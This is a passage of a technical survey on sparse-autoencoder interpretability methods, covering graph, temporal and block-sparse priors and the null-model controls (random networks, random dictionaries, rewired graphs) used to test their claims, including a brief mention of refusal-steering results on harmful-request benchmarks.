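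Yeon and colleagues argue that refusal depends on structure distributed across activations, so a standard SAE, which assumes independent latents, is a poor fit. On Llama-3-8B, adding the graph to an otherwise identical pipeline improved their measure of selective refusal by 20.1 points on JailbreakBench and 16.8 points on HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests. The method also kept refusals of harmless requests low and worked on models from the Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 families.

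This evaluation is not circular, because the penalty does not use any information about whether the model refuses a request. It also compares the pipeline with and without the graph, which is the right way to judge usefulness. The results are therefore good evidence that this penalty helps with steering, and someone who only wants safer behaviour may not need to know why.

They do not establish that the model organises its features according to the graph. A direction can cause refusals without being one that the model itself uses to decide when to refuse. The gain might also come from a part of the penalty that has little to do with the graph's edges. Since L = D − W, the penalty separates into

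dᵀLd = Σᵢ Dᵢᵢdᵢ² − Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ

The first sum shrinks every entry according to its neuron's total edge weight. Only the second sum depends on which pairs of neurons are connected.

Shrinking weights can improve steering without any graph. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* tested a small L2 penalty on the encoder and decoder weights of TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, a small language model. The steering success rate roughly doubled, and more features recurred across three training runs, while average interpretability scores hardly changed. The model and task differ from those of Yeon and colleagues, so this result does not explain their gain, but it makes a plain weight penalty an important comparison. Weight shrinkage would be a less convincing explanation of their gain if the decoder directions had fixed length and all neurons had the same total edge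 weight, because the first sum would then be constant.

Shuffling the graph's edges would test more directly whether the specific connections matter, because it would keep the general form of the penalty but change which neurons it connects. In their abstract, Yeon and colleagues compare the method with the pipeline without a graph, other steering methods and external guardrails, but do not mention a shuffled graph. If most of the 20.1-point gain remained after shuffling, it would come from smoothing or shrinkage in general. If the gain disappeared, the particular pattern of co-activation would matter for steering, although the graph might still reflect which neurons respond to the same topics rather than how the model produces refusals.

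## Priors on time and on groups of directions

A graph penalty requires the analyst to choose the graph's edges, but two other structural priors do not. Because text already has an order, the analyst can assume that some features change slowly from one token to the next. The analyst can also let decoder directions form groups that switch on and off together, where what each group represents is learned during training.

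What a result proves depends on how strongly the method favours it. A method **forces** a property if all its possible outputs have it. It **rewards** a property if having more of it improves the training objective. It **permits** a property if its outputs can have it but the method neither forces nor rewards it.

### A chain of tokens

A standard SAE treats the tokens of a text as independent. *Priors in Time* tested this assumption on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The activations at the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80 per cent of the variance at the current token. By comparison, 500 random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space would account for about 22 per cent if the variance were evenly spread. The activations also occupied more dimensions later in a text, and this growth almost disappeared when the researchers shuffled the token positions.

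Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, apply an assumption about time to part of an SAE. They reserve 20 per cent of the latents for high-level features, such as the topic of a passage, which should persist. The other 80 per cent are for low-level features, such as the part of speech, which can change at every token. The training loss has three terms:

- the reconstruction error using only the high-level latents
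- the reconstruction error using all the latents
- a temporal loss that compares the high-level latents at neighbouring tokens

The simplest temporal loss would be a squared difference. If zₜ is the vector of high-level strengths at token t, it is

Σₜ ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖²

This is the row penalty from the previous section, with a chain graph whose only edges join consecutive tokens and have weight one.

Over four tokens, a latent with strengths 0, 0, 4, 4 has energy 16, and one with strengths 0, 4, 0, 4 has energy 48. The penalty therefore favours a single change of topic over flickering. But strengths that rise in equal steps from 0 to 4 have an energy of only 5.3, so the penalty also favours blurring the change. Latents that never change have zero energy, as with any Laplacian penalty on a hidden layer.

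Bhalla and colleagues instead use a contrastive loss. Each training batch contains N pairs of neighbouring tokens, which the researchers shuffle so that the pairs come from varied texts. If sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the latents at the second token of pair i and the first token of pair j, the loss for pair i is

−log(exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ))

A second term does the same with the roles of the two tokens reversed. The loss is low when a token's latents resemble those of its own neighbour more than those of the other tokens in the batch. With N = 100, the loss is log 100, or 4.61, if all tokens have identical latents. It is 3.62 if neighbours match perfectly and unrelated tokens share no latents. The squared difference is zero in both cases, so only the contrastive loss distinguishes them. Cosine similarity ignores length, so training cannot reduce this loss by shrinking all the strengths.

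The contrast also assumes that every other text in the batch is different, even one on the same topic, so it favours latents that identify a particular text.

When Bhalla and colleagues used the squared difference instead, on the small model Pythia-160M, the latents explained slightly more of the variance and more of them stayed alive. However, probes that used five latents became 7 percentage points less accurate at identifying a passage's subject and 10 points less accurate at identifying which passage a token came from. The chain Laplacian penalty therefore worked, but was worse for finding high-level features. A different penalty weight might have narrowed the gap.

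### What smooth latents prove

The table compares three SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. The Matryoshka SAE has the same 20–80 split but no temporal loss. The jump measure is each latent's largest change between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation, averaged over latents. Lower values mean smoother latents.

| | Temporal | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
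| Jumps, all latents | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Jumps, high-level latents | 0.10 | 0.15 | – |
| Jumps, low-level latents | 0.15 | 0.12 | – |

The loss rewards smooth high-level latents, so the fall from 0.15 to 0.10 mainly shows that training worked. The average over all latents hardly changed, and the low-level latents became less smooth. The temporal loss seems to have sorted slow and fast features into separate groups more than it made the SAE smoother overall.

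The smooth latents are still evidence about what the activations contain, because the encoder receives one activation at a time, without access to the neighbouring tokens. If a latent stays active throughout a new passage about genetics and is inactive elsewhere, the activation at each token in the passage must contain information about the passage. The prior selects this persistent information from among the things an SAE could represent.

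In one test, the researchers joined unrelated texts. The most active latents changed at the joins, but some stayed active in later, unrelated passages. The researchers suggest that the model retains earlier context. Running the later passage by itself would check this, because those latents should then be inactive if they are right.

The temporal SAE did clearly better than the other SAEs at identifying which exam question a token came from and which subject the question belonged to, with little or no loss of accuracy on parts of speech. The result on subjects is more informative. The contrastive loss trains almost the same ability as identifying the question, but it does not reward grouping questions by subject, since it pushes apart two biology questions just as it does a biology question and a history question.

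The choice of pairs affects what the latents represent. When Bhalla and colleagues paired each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour, accuracy at identifying the passage rose by 11 points and accuracy at identifying parts of speech fell by 10. If an analyst finds that a model's features are mostly about context, that result may be partly due to how the pairs were chosen.

The loss doesn't include the model's outputs, so steering is a more independent test. Across 30 features, steering with high-level latents gave a better trade-off between expressing the feature and keeping the text coherent than steering with latents from the other SAEs. But steering usually adds a direction at every token, which suits latents trained to stay active, so the result is good evidence that the latents are useful but weaker evidence that the model itself separates slow features from fast ones.

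The researchers also used the SAE to study a dataset in which people had chosen the less harmful of two responses. Latents for formal language and for transition phrases were more active on the rejected responses, so the researchers suspected that the two groups differed in length. In the first 1,000 examples, rejected responses averaged 49.2 tokens and chosen ones 37.8. This count confirms the difference without relying on the SAE, but it describes the dataset rather than the network.

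### Codes that average earlier tokens

*Priors in Time* uses a method called Temporal Feature Analysis. The conference version calls it a Temporal SAE, but it is not the method described above. Temporal Feature Analysis splits each activation into a predictable part and a novel part. An attention layer computes the code for the predictable part, roughly as a weighted average of the codes of earlier tokens. A standard SAE then encodes what remains, so the independence assumption applies only to the novel part.

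The predictable codes trace very smooth paths through a conversation. Their tortuosity, a measure of how much a path twists, was about 2, compared with 25 to 30 for standard SAEs and for the novel codes. But averaging over tokens makes almost any path smooth. If each token had an independent random number, the average of the first 99 and the average of the first 100 would have a correlation of 0.995. Learned attention weights can change abruptly, so the method does not guarantee smoothness, but it nearly does. Because the encoder itself combines tokens, a smooth path is much weaker evidence about any single activation than it is for the temporal SAE of Bhalla and colleagues.

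Averaging could also explain some of the more striking results. In 50 stories written by GPT-5, predictable codes were much more similar within an event than across events. But tokens in the same event are usually closer together in the text, so their codes could be similar because they average over nearly the same earlier tokens. Comparing pairs of tokens within an event to equally distant pairs that span an event boundary would show whether the boundary itself affects similarity.

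In another experiment, Gemma read a random walk of 500 tokens over a small graph with a word assigned to each node. Plotting the predictable codes with principal component analysis recovered the graph. This could happen even with a random vector for every word, provided recent tokens have the most weight, because words joined by an edge keep following one another in the walk.

The researchers then replaced the final token's representation with that of another node. For four of the nine nodes, the model's predictions changed to match the new node's neighbours. No edit based on a standard SAE or on the novel codes worked. The four successes are the strongest evidence for the method, because averaging alone cannot make the model respond to an edit, but the edit failed for the other five nodes.

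The method allows the predictable part to be small, so its size could be informative. At layer 26 of Llama, about four-fifths of the way through the network, the novel part dominated. The researchers suggest that later layers discard context to predict the next token. But the novel part also dominated in many failed training runs on Llama until the researchers changed how the method selects active latents, so the result at layer 26 may partly reflect training problems.

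### Why one feature can need many latents

Grouping directions addresses a problem with standard SAEs, which often spread a curved feature over many latents. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) gives two reasons for this spreading.

One reason is geometric. Suppose a feature's points lie on a ring of radius 1, and only one latent may be active at a time. A latent can match a point's distance from the centre but not its angle, so the error is the sine of the angle between the latent's direction and the point's. Keeping the error below 0.1 means each latent covers only 11.5 degrees, so the ring needs 32 latents. The same calculation gives at least about 400 latents for an ordinary sphere and 4,700 for a sphere in four dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the number grows exponentially with the feature's dimension d.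 The requirement weakens if several latents may be active together, and disappears once d may be active.

Most SAEs allow enough active latents to avoid splitting, so the second reason matters more. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, can reconstruct the ring exactly. A point at 45 degrees needs two of them at strength 0.71 each, for a total L1 penalty of 1.41. A single latent pointing at it needs a strength of only 1. Averaged over the ring, the penalty is 1.27 with four latents and approaches 1 as the number grows. Training can therefore reduce the loss by splitting the ring even when a few latents already reconstruct it exactly. The proof is for the L1 objective, so it does not directly cover designs that keep only the k strongest latents.

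### Sparsity over blocks

*Structuring Sparsity* replaces single latents with blocks. Its block-sparse featurizers work as follows:

1. The encoder computes a strength, positive or negative, for every direction.
2. The strengths form blocks of a fixed size b, such as three.
3. The featurizer computes the length of each block's vector of strengths.
4. It keeps the k longest blocks and sets all the others to zero.
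5. The decoder multiplies each remaining strength by its direction and adds up the results.

For example, suppose k = 1, one block has strengths (3, −4), and another has strengths (4.5, 0). Their lengths are 5 and 4.5, so the featurizer keeps the first block, even though the second contains the largest single strength. An active block can combine its directions in any way.

The strengths can be negative because there is no ReLU. With only positive strengths, a block of two directions could reach only part of its plane, like two latents of a standard SAE. Selecting blocks by length means that rotating a block's axes changes nothing, so individual axes have no meaning. The researchers use a block's length to tell how strongly a concept is present, and the position of its contribution to tell which variety of the concept it is.

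Of the three versions, the vanilla one follows the steps above. The Grassmannian version also makes the directions within each block perpendicular and uses the same directions in the encoder and decoder. The Group Lasso version shrinks every block's length by a learned amount instead of keeping a fixed number of blocks.

*Structuring Sparsity* tested its featurizer on artificial data with 128 known features in 128 dimensions. Half the features were single directions and half were curved shapes, and each data point contained four of them. The best-matching block recovered between 93 and 97 per cent of a feature's variance on average, compared with about 53 per cent for a TopK SAE and 99 per cent for a method given the true subspaces. The researchers built the data to satisfy the featurizer's assumptions, so the test shows that the featurizer works when those assumptions hold.

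### Shorter descriptions and a single curve feature

The true features of real activations are unknown, so featurizers cannot be compared by how well they recover them. Reconstruction error is not a fair measure either, because it always falls as blocks get larger. The researchers therefore estimated how many bits each featurizer needs to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy. The total includes the bits needed to specify which blocks are active, their strengths, and the remaining error, plus a share of the bits needed to describe the directions.

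Grouping directions into blocks saves bits mainly in the first part. Choosing 16 of 4,096 blocks of three directions each takes 148 bits, while choosing the same 48 directions individually from 12,288 takes 449 bits.

On DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, the Grassmannian version gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four directions. The vanilla version did best with blocks of one to three, where a block of one is an SAE with signed strengths. The researchers regard only the general direction of the effect as reliable. The comparison also stopped at 64 active latents or blocks, so the SAEs never had more than 64 active directions, while the block versions had up to 384. An SAE with more active latents might do better, although it would need many more bits to identify them.

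Blocks also gave smoother maps of where a concept appears in an image, even though training did not penalise differences between neighbouring patches. With 64 active units, the maps were about five times smoother for blocks of four than for single directions. Part of this smoothness may be automatic, because as a point moves round a ring, its coordinates change but its length stays the same.

Earlier work on InceptionV1 found curve detectors, first neurons and later SAE latents, that each respond to curves at a narrow range of angles. A single Grassmannian block with 16 directions was active at every angle and represented the angles as one closed loop. This suggests that the separate latents were pieces of one feature.

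A wave that repeats once per turn accounts for 59 per cent of the loop's variance, and waves that repeat two and three times account for 18 and 12 per cent, so the loop is not a plain circle. To test whether the faster waves came from noise or from the analysis, the researchers kept only the slowest wave in the block's input and replaced the rest with noise of equal energy. The two faster waves then accounted for 0.04 per cent of the variance each. The faster waves were also present in the raw activations, so the block did not create them.

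*Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* describes the faster waves as further features and as symmetries the model has learned. The noise test does not support this interpretation, because any ring on which similarity falls smoothly with distance can contain faster waves, as the ring of months does, and random noise is not smooth. A smooth ring with no special symmetry would be a better comparison. Some curve-detecting neurons respond equally to a curve and its 180-degree rotation, which fits the two-cycle wave, but changing that wave and observing those neurons would be a stronger test.

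### How many dimensions does a concept have?

The researchers also gave each block 16 directions in DINOv3 and measured how many it used. Their main measure was stable rank, the total variance of a block's strengths divided by the variance along its strongest direction. It is 1 if a block uses only one direction and 16 if it uses all 16 equally. The average was about 3, and Fel and colleagues report that blocks rarely exceeded 4. They conclude that most concepts in vision models have several dimensions, typically two to four.

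The stable rank of 3 is informative because the method does not favor a low rank. The vanilla and Grassmannian versions allow a block to use all 16 dimensions without penalty. The method's prior treats an active block's strengths as uniformly distributed in a 16-dimensional ball, which would give a stable rank of 16. Larger blocks also reduce the reconstruction error, so the training objective favors filling them.

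A block with a stable rank of about 3 can still vary along all 16 of its directions. If the variances along those directions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/16, the stable rank is 3.4, although there is no sharp drop after the third direction. Effective rank, which is based on the entropy of the variances, is 10.6 for the same block. *Structuring Sparsity* reports that effective rank was 60 to 66 per cent of the available dimensions for these two versions, or about 10 out of 16. The published averages are therefore close to what a steady decline in variance would produce.

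The claim that most concepts have more than one dimension is harder to support. The featurizer limits how many blocks are active, but not how many directions, so putting two one-dimensional features in the same block lets another block be active. If snow and skiing often appear together, a single block might represent both. A block containing three independent features of equal variance would have a stable rank of 3, the same as a block containing one three-dimensional concept.

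A null model could distinguish these cases. For example, one could build artificial activations from one-dimensional features that occur together as often as those in DINOv3, then train the same featurizer on them. If the blocks still had a stable rank of about 3, the original result would be weak evidence about the dimension of concepts. *Structuring Sparsity* has a null model for the waves in the curve block but none for the rank of blocks.

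There is better evidence for some individual blocks. The researchers rendered twelve objects under a moving sun and searched for blocks that followed the lighting. One block was active for all twelve objects, and its length tracked the brightness of the scene at every height of the sun. In the image generator SDXL, moving within a block for pretzels produced pretzels of different shapes. These results suggest that some blocks represent coherent variation, but the researchers chose the examples, so the results do not show how common such blocks are.

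Blocks in the Group Lasso version had an effective rank of only about 2.7 out of 16, which the researchers attribute to the penalty's shrinkage. The featurizer of Dalili and Mahdavi penalises rank directly. It selects groups of directions in much the same way, but adds a penalty on the nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values), which can reduce a group's weaker directions to zero just as an L1 penalty removes weak latents. Low-dimensional groups from this method are therefore weaker evidence about a model than low-dimensional blocks from the vanilla or Grassmannian version.

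The practical results do not depend on that interpretation. On GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi report less feature splitting than with standard SAEs, and equal or better overall performance with about half as many training tokens. The reduction in splitting follows partly from the design, because one group replaces many latents, but the saving in training data does not. That saving is consistent with their proof that learning a subspace takes far fewer examples than covering it with single directions.

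## Controls with random models, random dictionaries and shuffled graphs

The stable rank of blocks in *Structuring Sparsity* and the steering gain that Yeon and colleagues got from a graph penalty still need to be compared with a null model, which is a version of the data, network, dictionary or graph with the claimed structure removed. If the same method finds the structure just as strongly in the null model, the original result was not evidence for it.

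A difference between the real result and the null model is harder to interpret. It rules out only explanations based on properties that the null model preserves, so a null model that preserves few properties can make almost anything look significant.

### What a researcher can remove

| What the researcher randomises | What stays the same | Explanation under test |
|---|---|---|
| The network's trained weights | The text and the architecture | The features come from the text or the architecture, not from what the network learned |
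| The SAE's directions | The trained network and the number of latents | With so many latents, some would score well by chance |
| The graph's edges | The number of edges at each node | Any similar graph would give the same result |
| The labels | The data and the number of items with each label | The method is flexible enough to fit any labels |

A result can pass one of these controls and fail another. Suppose an SAE has a latent that is active only on the word "June". If we shuffle the labels that mark where "June" occurs, the latent no longer matches them, so the original match was not a coincidence. But an SAE trained on a random network might have the same latent, because even a random network gives each word its own vector.

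### Random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three randomised versions of them. The first version replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. The second did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. The third used Pythia's weights from before training. As a further control, the researchers kept the trained network but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so a token such as "June" had no consistent representation.

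An automated method scored 100 latents from each SAE. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent from the texts that activated it most. The model then saw texts with some tokens marked, and used the explanation to judge whether these were the tokens that activated the latent.

For the largest Pythia model, the trained and randomised networks had overlapping scores, while the control with inconsistent embeddings scored near chance. The randomised versions of the smallest model scored relatively low, so the overlap depends on model size. Reconstruction measures for the trained and randomised networks were also closer to each other than to those for the control.

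The latents themselves differed between trained and random networks. Examples from the random networks include latents for "trainers", "papers" and "small". To measure how widely each latent responded, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of its activity over tokens, which is zero if the latent is active on a single token and three bits if its activity is spread evenly over eight. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers. In random networks, it was lower and did not show this rise, and latents that responded to many tokens tended to have poor explanations. Only the trained network had latents that responded to many tokens and still matched their explanations well.

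Commenters in an online discussion of the result, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, gave the same explanation for the similar scores. Single-token latents are the easiest to explain, so a random network with many of them gets a high average. One commenter quoted a control that Anthropic ran in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. The control produced many single-token features, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for the others. The average score therefore does not reflect a real difference between trained and random networks, and comparing only latents that respond to several tokens would be a fairer test.

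Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why an SAE can find anything in a random network. One is that the input is already in superposition and the network preserves it. If an input is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of strengths and the columns of D are directions, multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the strengths are the same, so they are just as sparse. The other possible reason is that random networks make their inputs sparser. SAEs could reconstruct the outputs of a random two-layer network with fewer or weaker latents than they needed for the word vectors fed into it. The same happened when the inputs were Gaussian noise. The paper leaves open which effect matters more in transformers.

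On either account, the SAE may correctly describe a random network's activations, but it would be a mistake to conclude from a high score that the network learned the features.

This control matters most when the inputs already consist of meaningful units. Heap and colleagues discuss earlier work on chess, which found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They point out that a rare concept in text often has its own rare word, whereas a useful concept in chess, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

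### When good reconstruction misses the features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) started with artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each data point from about 20 of them. They then trained four SAE designs on this data, with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time to match it. They counted a feature as recovered if at least one decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

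In a version where feature frequency ranged from about one data point in 16 to one in 316,000, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7 to 9 per cent.

Part of this gap comes from counting rare and common features equally. With the frequencies they used, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all occurrences, so an SAE that recovered only those could explain much of the variance. The recovered features were in fact mostly the common ones.

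This does not explain their other result, in which every feature was equally common. The three designs still explained about 67 per cent of the variance, but BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, so the features were recoverable. This is strong evidence that an SAE can reconstruct data well using almost none of the directions that generated it. TopK's success may not carry over to real networks, because random versions of TopK were competitive with the trained one on a language model.

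### Partly random sparse autoencoders

The true features of a language model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues instead compared trained SAEs with three partly random ones:

- the decoder directions stay fixed at random values, while the encoder learns
- the decoder directions can learn, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values
- the encoder directions stay fixed at random values, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn

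They report that these baselines match trained SAEs, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The probing test picks the one latent that best separates two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately it classifies new texts. The editing test replaces latents for "Paris" with latents for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language people speak in the city.

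The two figures for probing and editing come from different baselines. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs.

| | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder nearly fixed | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

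Every baseline does worse than the trained SAE in at least one column. Across the designs, layers and models tested, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. It is therefore too strong to say that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, but the gaps in probing are small. The SAE with a fixed decoder kept 87 per cent of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5.

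This is less surprising because probing uses only the strengths of the latents, and the encoder that computes them was fully trained. The fixed encoder is a better control for probing, and it kept about 63 per cent of the advantage. Even with a fixed encoder, though, the language model was trained. If the model gives similar texts similar activations, a random direction will tend to be most active on texts that have something in common. About 30 per cent of latents with a fixed encoder had interpretability scores above 0.7, and some of that may come from how the model organises its activations.

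The nearly fixed decoder is also less random than it seems. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which allows it to turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to a feature can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such a decoder has essentially no chance of matching an arbitrary feature exactly, but a similarity of 0.6 may be enough for a successful edit. When they raised the limit to 0.95, a direction starting at right angles to a feature could reach a similarity of at most about 0.31, yet the editing score fell only to 0.68. This result is better evidence that the test does not require accurate directions.

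Another weakness of the editing score is that an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, because the score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone. On Llama-3-8B, one random SAE explained none of the variance and had a probing score of exactly chance, yet its editing score was 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. The test barely separates a trained SAE from a broken one on that model, but on Gemma it does separate the trained SAE (0.72) from the one with a fixed decoder (0.55).

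An independent audit, Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, also found problems with the metrics in SAEBench, the test suite that supplied the probing test. Two of the suite's other metrics failed several checks, and the rest were noisier and worse at telling SAEs apart than researchers had assumed. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their work as a critique of evaluation, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each metric.

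### Agreement between training runs

Another control retrains the SAE on the same network and data, changing only its random initialization. If a latent corresponds to something definite in the activations, a second run should find it too, but often it doesn't. Paulo and Belrose (2025), cited by Korznikov and colleagues, found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features.

To measure agreement between two SAEs, researchers take each decoder direction in one, find its highest cosine similarity with any direction in the other, and average the results. Two random dictionaries score above zero on this measure because each direction is compared with many others and only the best match counts. In 128 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.09 in absolute value, but the best match among 1,000 random directions has a similarity of about 0.28.

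Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports agreement between SAEs relative to agreement between random dictionaries. On a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, the SAEs' reconstruction stopped improving after 20 passes through the data. Agreement between TopK SAEs was still no better than random then, but it rose for more than 1,000 passes and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the random value. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* similarly found that, with limited compute, reconstruction could seem to have converged while agreement was within 1.5 per cent of the random value.

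The experiments with partly random SAEs suggest why two runs agree so little. In one run by Korznikov and colleagues, a JumpReLU SAE explained 80 per cent of the variance after a twentieth of its training and 86 per cent at the end. Most decoder directions had hardly moved from their random starting values. Two runs start from unrelated directions, so they cannot agree much until those directions move.

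Multiples of the random value are hard to compare between networks. On Pythia-410M, whose activations have 1,024 dimensions, Liu found agreement of 4.3 to 4.7 times random, compared with 2.44 times for the arithmetic network. But with a few thousand latents, the random value in 1,024 dimensions is only about 0.11, so Pythia's agreement is about 0.5, lower than the arithmetic network's 0.73. A fairer scale would give random dictionaries 0 and identical ones 1. On that scale, the arithmetic network scores about 0.61 and Pythia about 0.44.

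The random value also depends on how the random directions are drawn. The calculation above allows them to point anywhere, but activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others. If nearly all the variation were in 50 of the 1,024 dimensions, two SAEs with 3,000 random directions each within those 50 dimensions would have an agreement of about 0.48. An observed value of 0.5 would then be almost exactly random, even though it is 4.5 times the random value calculated above. A better null model would draw directions with the same covariance as the activations, as Korznikov and colleagues did for some of their random SAEs.

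High agreement can also be temporary. In one of Liu's experiments, restarting dead latents during training raised agreement to 0.888 after ten passes, but agreement then fell below the level without restarts. The temporary rise may have occurred because both runs restarted their latents in similar directions, for example towards inputs they reconstructed badly.

A structure that appears in every run may still come from the featurizer's prior rather than the network. If a featurizer has a penalty that arranges the months in a ring, every run may produce the same ring. Agreement between runs makes an accident of initialisation less likely, but it doesn't rule out the prior, because all the runs share it.

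### Rewiring a graph

Shuffling a graph requires some care. If a researcher places edges completely at random, the new graph may differ from the original in many ways. For example, a neuron that had 200 edges may now have 12. The standard solution is to swap the ends of pairs of edges:

1. Choose two edges at random, such as A–B and C–D.
2. Replace them with A–D and C–B.
3. Reject the swap if it joins a node to itself or duplicates an existing edge.
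4. Repeat many times.

Each of the four nodes loses one edge and gains one, so every node keeps its degree, the number of edges it has.

Suppose a graph has six nodes in two separate triangles, 1–2–3 and 4–5–6. Replacing the edges 1–2 and 4–5 with 1–5 and 4–2 turns the triangles into a single ring, 1–3–2–4–6–5. Every node still has two edges, but the two clusters have disappeared. If nodes 1, 2 and 3 have score 0 and the others have score 1, the smoothness energy rises from 0 to 2.

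This control would suit the steering penalty of Yeon and colleagues. If all edges have the same weight, rewiring changes which neurons are connected but not how much the penalty shrinks each neuron's entry. If the weights differ, the researcher would also have to preserve each node's total weight, for example by swapping only edges of similar weight.

### Loops that depend on the null model

*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026) illustrates how much the choice of null model matters. In this study, an AI system proposed and tested 141 hypotheses about how scGPT and Geneformer, two models trained on gene activity in single cells, represent genes.

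One hypothesis was that the genes form loops in scGPT's activations. The test joins points closer than a certain distance, gradually increases that distance, and measures how long loops last before they fill in. The first null model shuffled each coordinate separately across genes. If we did this to twelve months on a ring, January might get March's horizontal position and October's vertical position. Each coordinate would keep the same set of values, but the ring would be gone. scGPT had significantly more loop structure than this null model in 11 of 12 layers for one set of lung data, and in all 12 layers for immune data and a second set of lung data.

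The second null model rewired the nearest-neighbour graph while preserving each node's degree, and none of 24 tests was significant against it. Kendiukhov concludes that the loops are real but depend on exactly which genes are neighbours, rather than being a robust property of the overall geometry.

Rewired graphs are a good null model for clusters but not necessarily for loops, because rewiring can create loops. This may be a simpler explanation for the second result. In the example above, the original graph had no open loops, since a triangle of mutual neighbours counts as filled, but rewiring produced one large open loop. Nearest-neighbour graphs usually contain many triangles, and rewiring destroys most of them. The real activations could therefore have many loops without having more than the rewired graphs. Whether this happened depends on how the tests converted the rewired graphs into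 distances.

Shuffling coordinates has the opposite problem because it removes every relation between them. A significant result therefore shows only that the coordinates are related in some way. Neither null model is a close test of the claim that genes form loops. A closer one might generate points with the same clusters and overall shape as the real data, but without loops.

Another test used a null model better suited to its claim. Distances based on random walks over the neighbour graph were better than straight-line distances at identifying pairs of genes in which one regulates the other. They improved AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true pair above a false one, by 0.017. But genes that are active in the same cells tend to be close together whether or not one regulates the other. When Kendiukhov shuffled labels only among pairs with similar joint activity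 and similar degree, the improvement shrank to 0.008 and was no longer significant in two of the three datasets.

The original improvement is still evidence that these distances help find regulatory pairs, but it is much weaker evidence that scGPT represents regulation separately from joint activity. Researchers therefore have to state which claim they are testing before they choose the null model.

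About 27 of the 141 hypotheses passed their main control, and fewer than 15 passed the strictest one, which compared a result with all the null models at once. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about seven of 141 independent tests would pass by chance. But the AI system used earlier results to choose later hypotheses, so the tests weren't independent, and it is hard to say how many of the 27 are false positives.

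Adding prior knowledge also made some results look stronger than they were. One test, which combined clusters in the activations with a database of which genes activate or repress others, improved AUROC by 0.094 and passed its controls in every group of tests. As the system added further databases of gene functions and protein interactions, the improvement rose to 0.134, but in the end none of nine groups passed the controls. The extra information helped the null models too, so the higher score was weaker evidence about what scGPT had learned.

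### Structure that appears after a projection

*The Geometry of Concepts* (2025) looks for structure in the decoder directions of SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B. The researchers grouped 16,000 latents into "lobes" by how often they were active in the same stretch of text, without using their directions. Latents in the same lobe also tended to point in similar directions. One lobe contained latents for mathematics and code.

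In one control, shuffling the group labels gave a result 954 standard deviations below the real one. In the other, replacing the decoder directions with random ones gave a result 74 standard deviations below it. Both differences are too large to be due to chance.

These figures do not measure how strong the relation is. A classifier that guesses which of two equal lobes each of 3,200 latents belongs to would be right 50 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points. An accuracy of only 55 per cent would therefore be more than five standard deviations above chance. The controls also do not show where the lobes come from. Training an SAE on a randomised Gemma with the same text would test whether the lobes reflect something the network learned.

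The researchers compared the overall shape of the cloud of decoder directions with a null model, a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. The real cloud was clearly different, but few people would expect it to match. A comparison with the activations was more useful, and showed that the variance of the decoder directions was concentrated in fewer dimensions than that of the activations.

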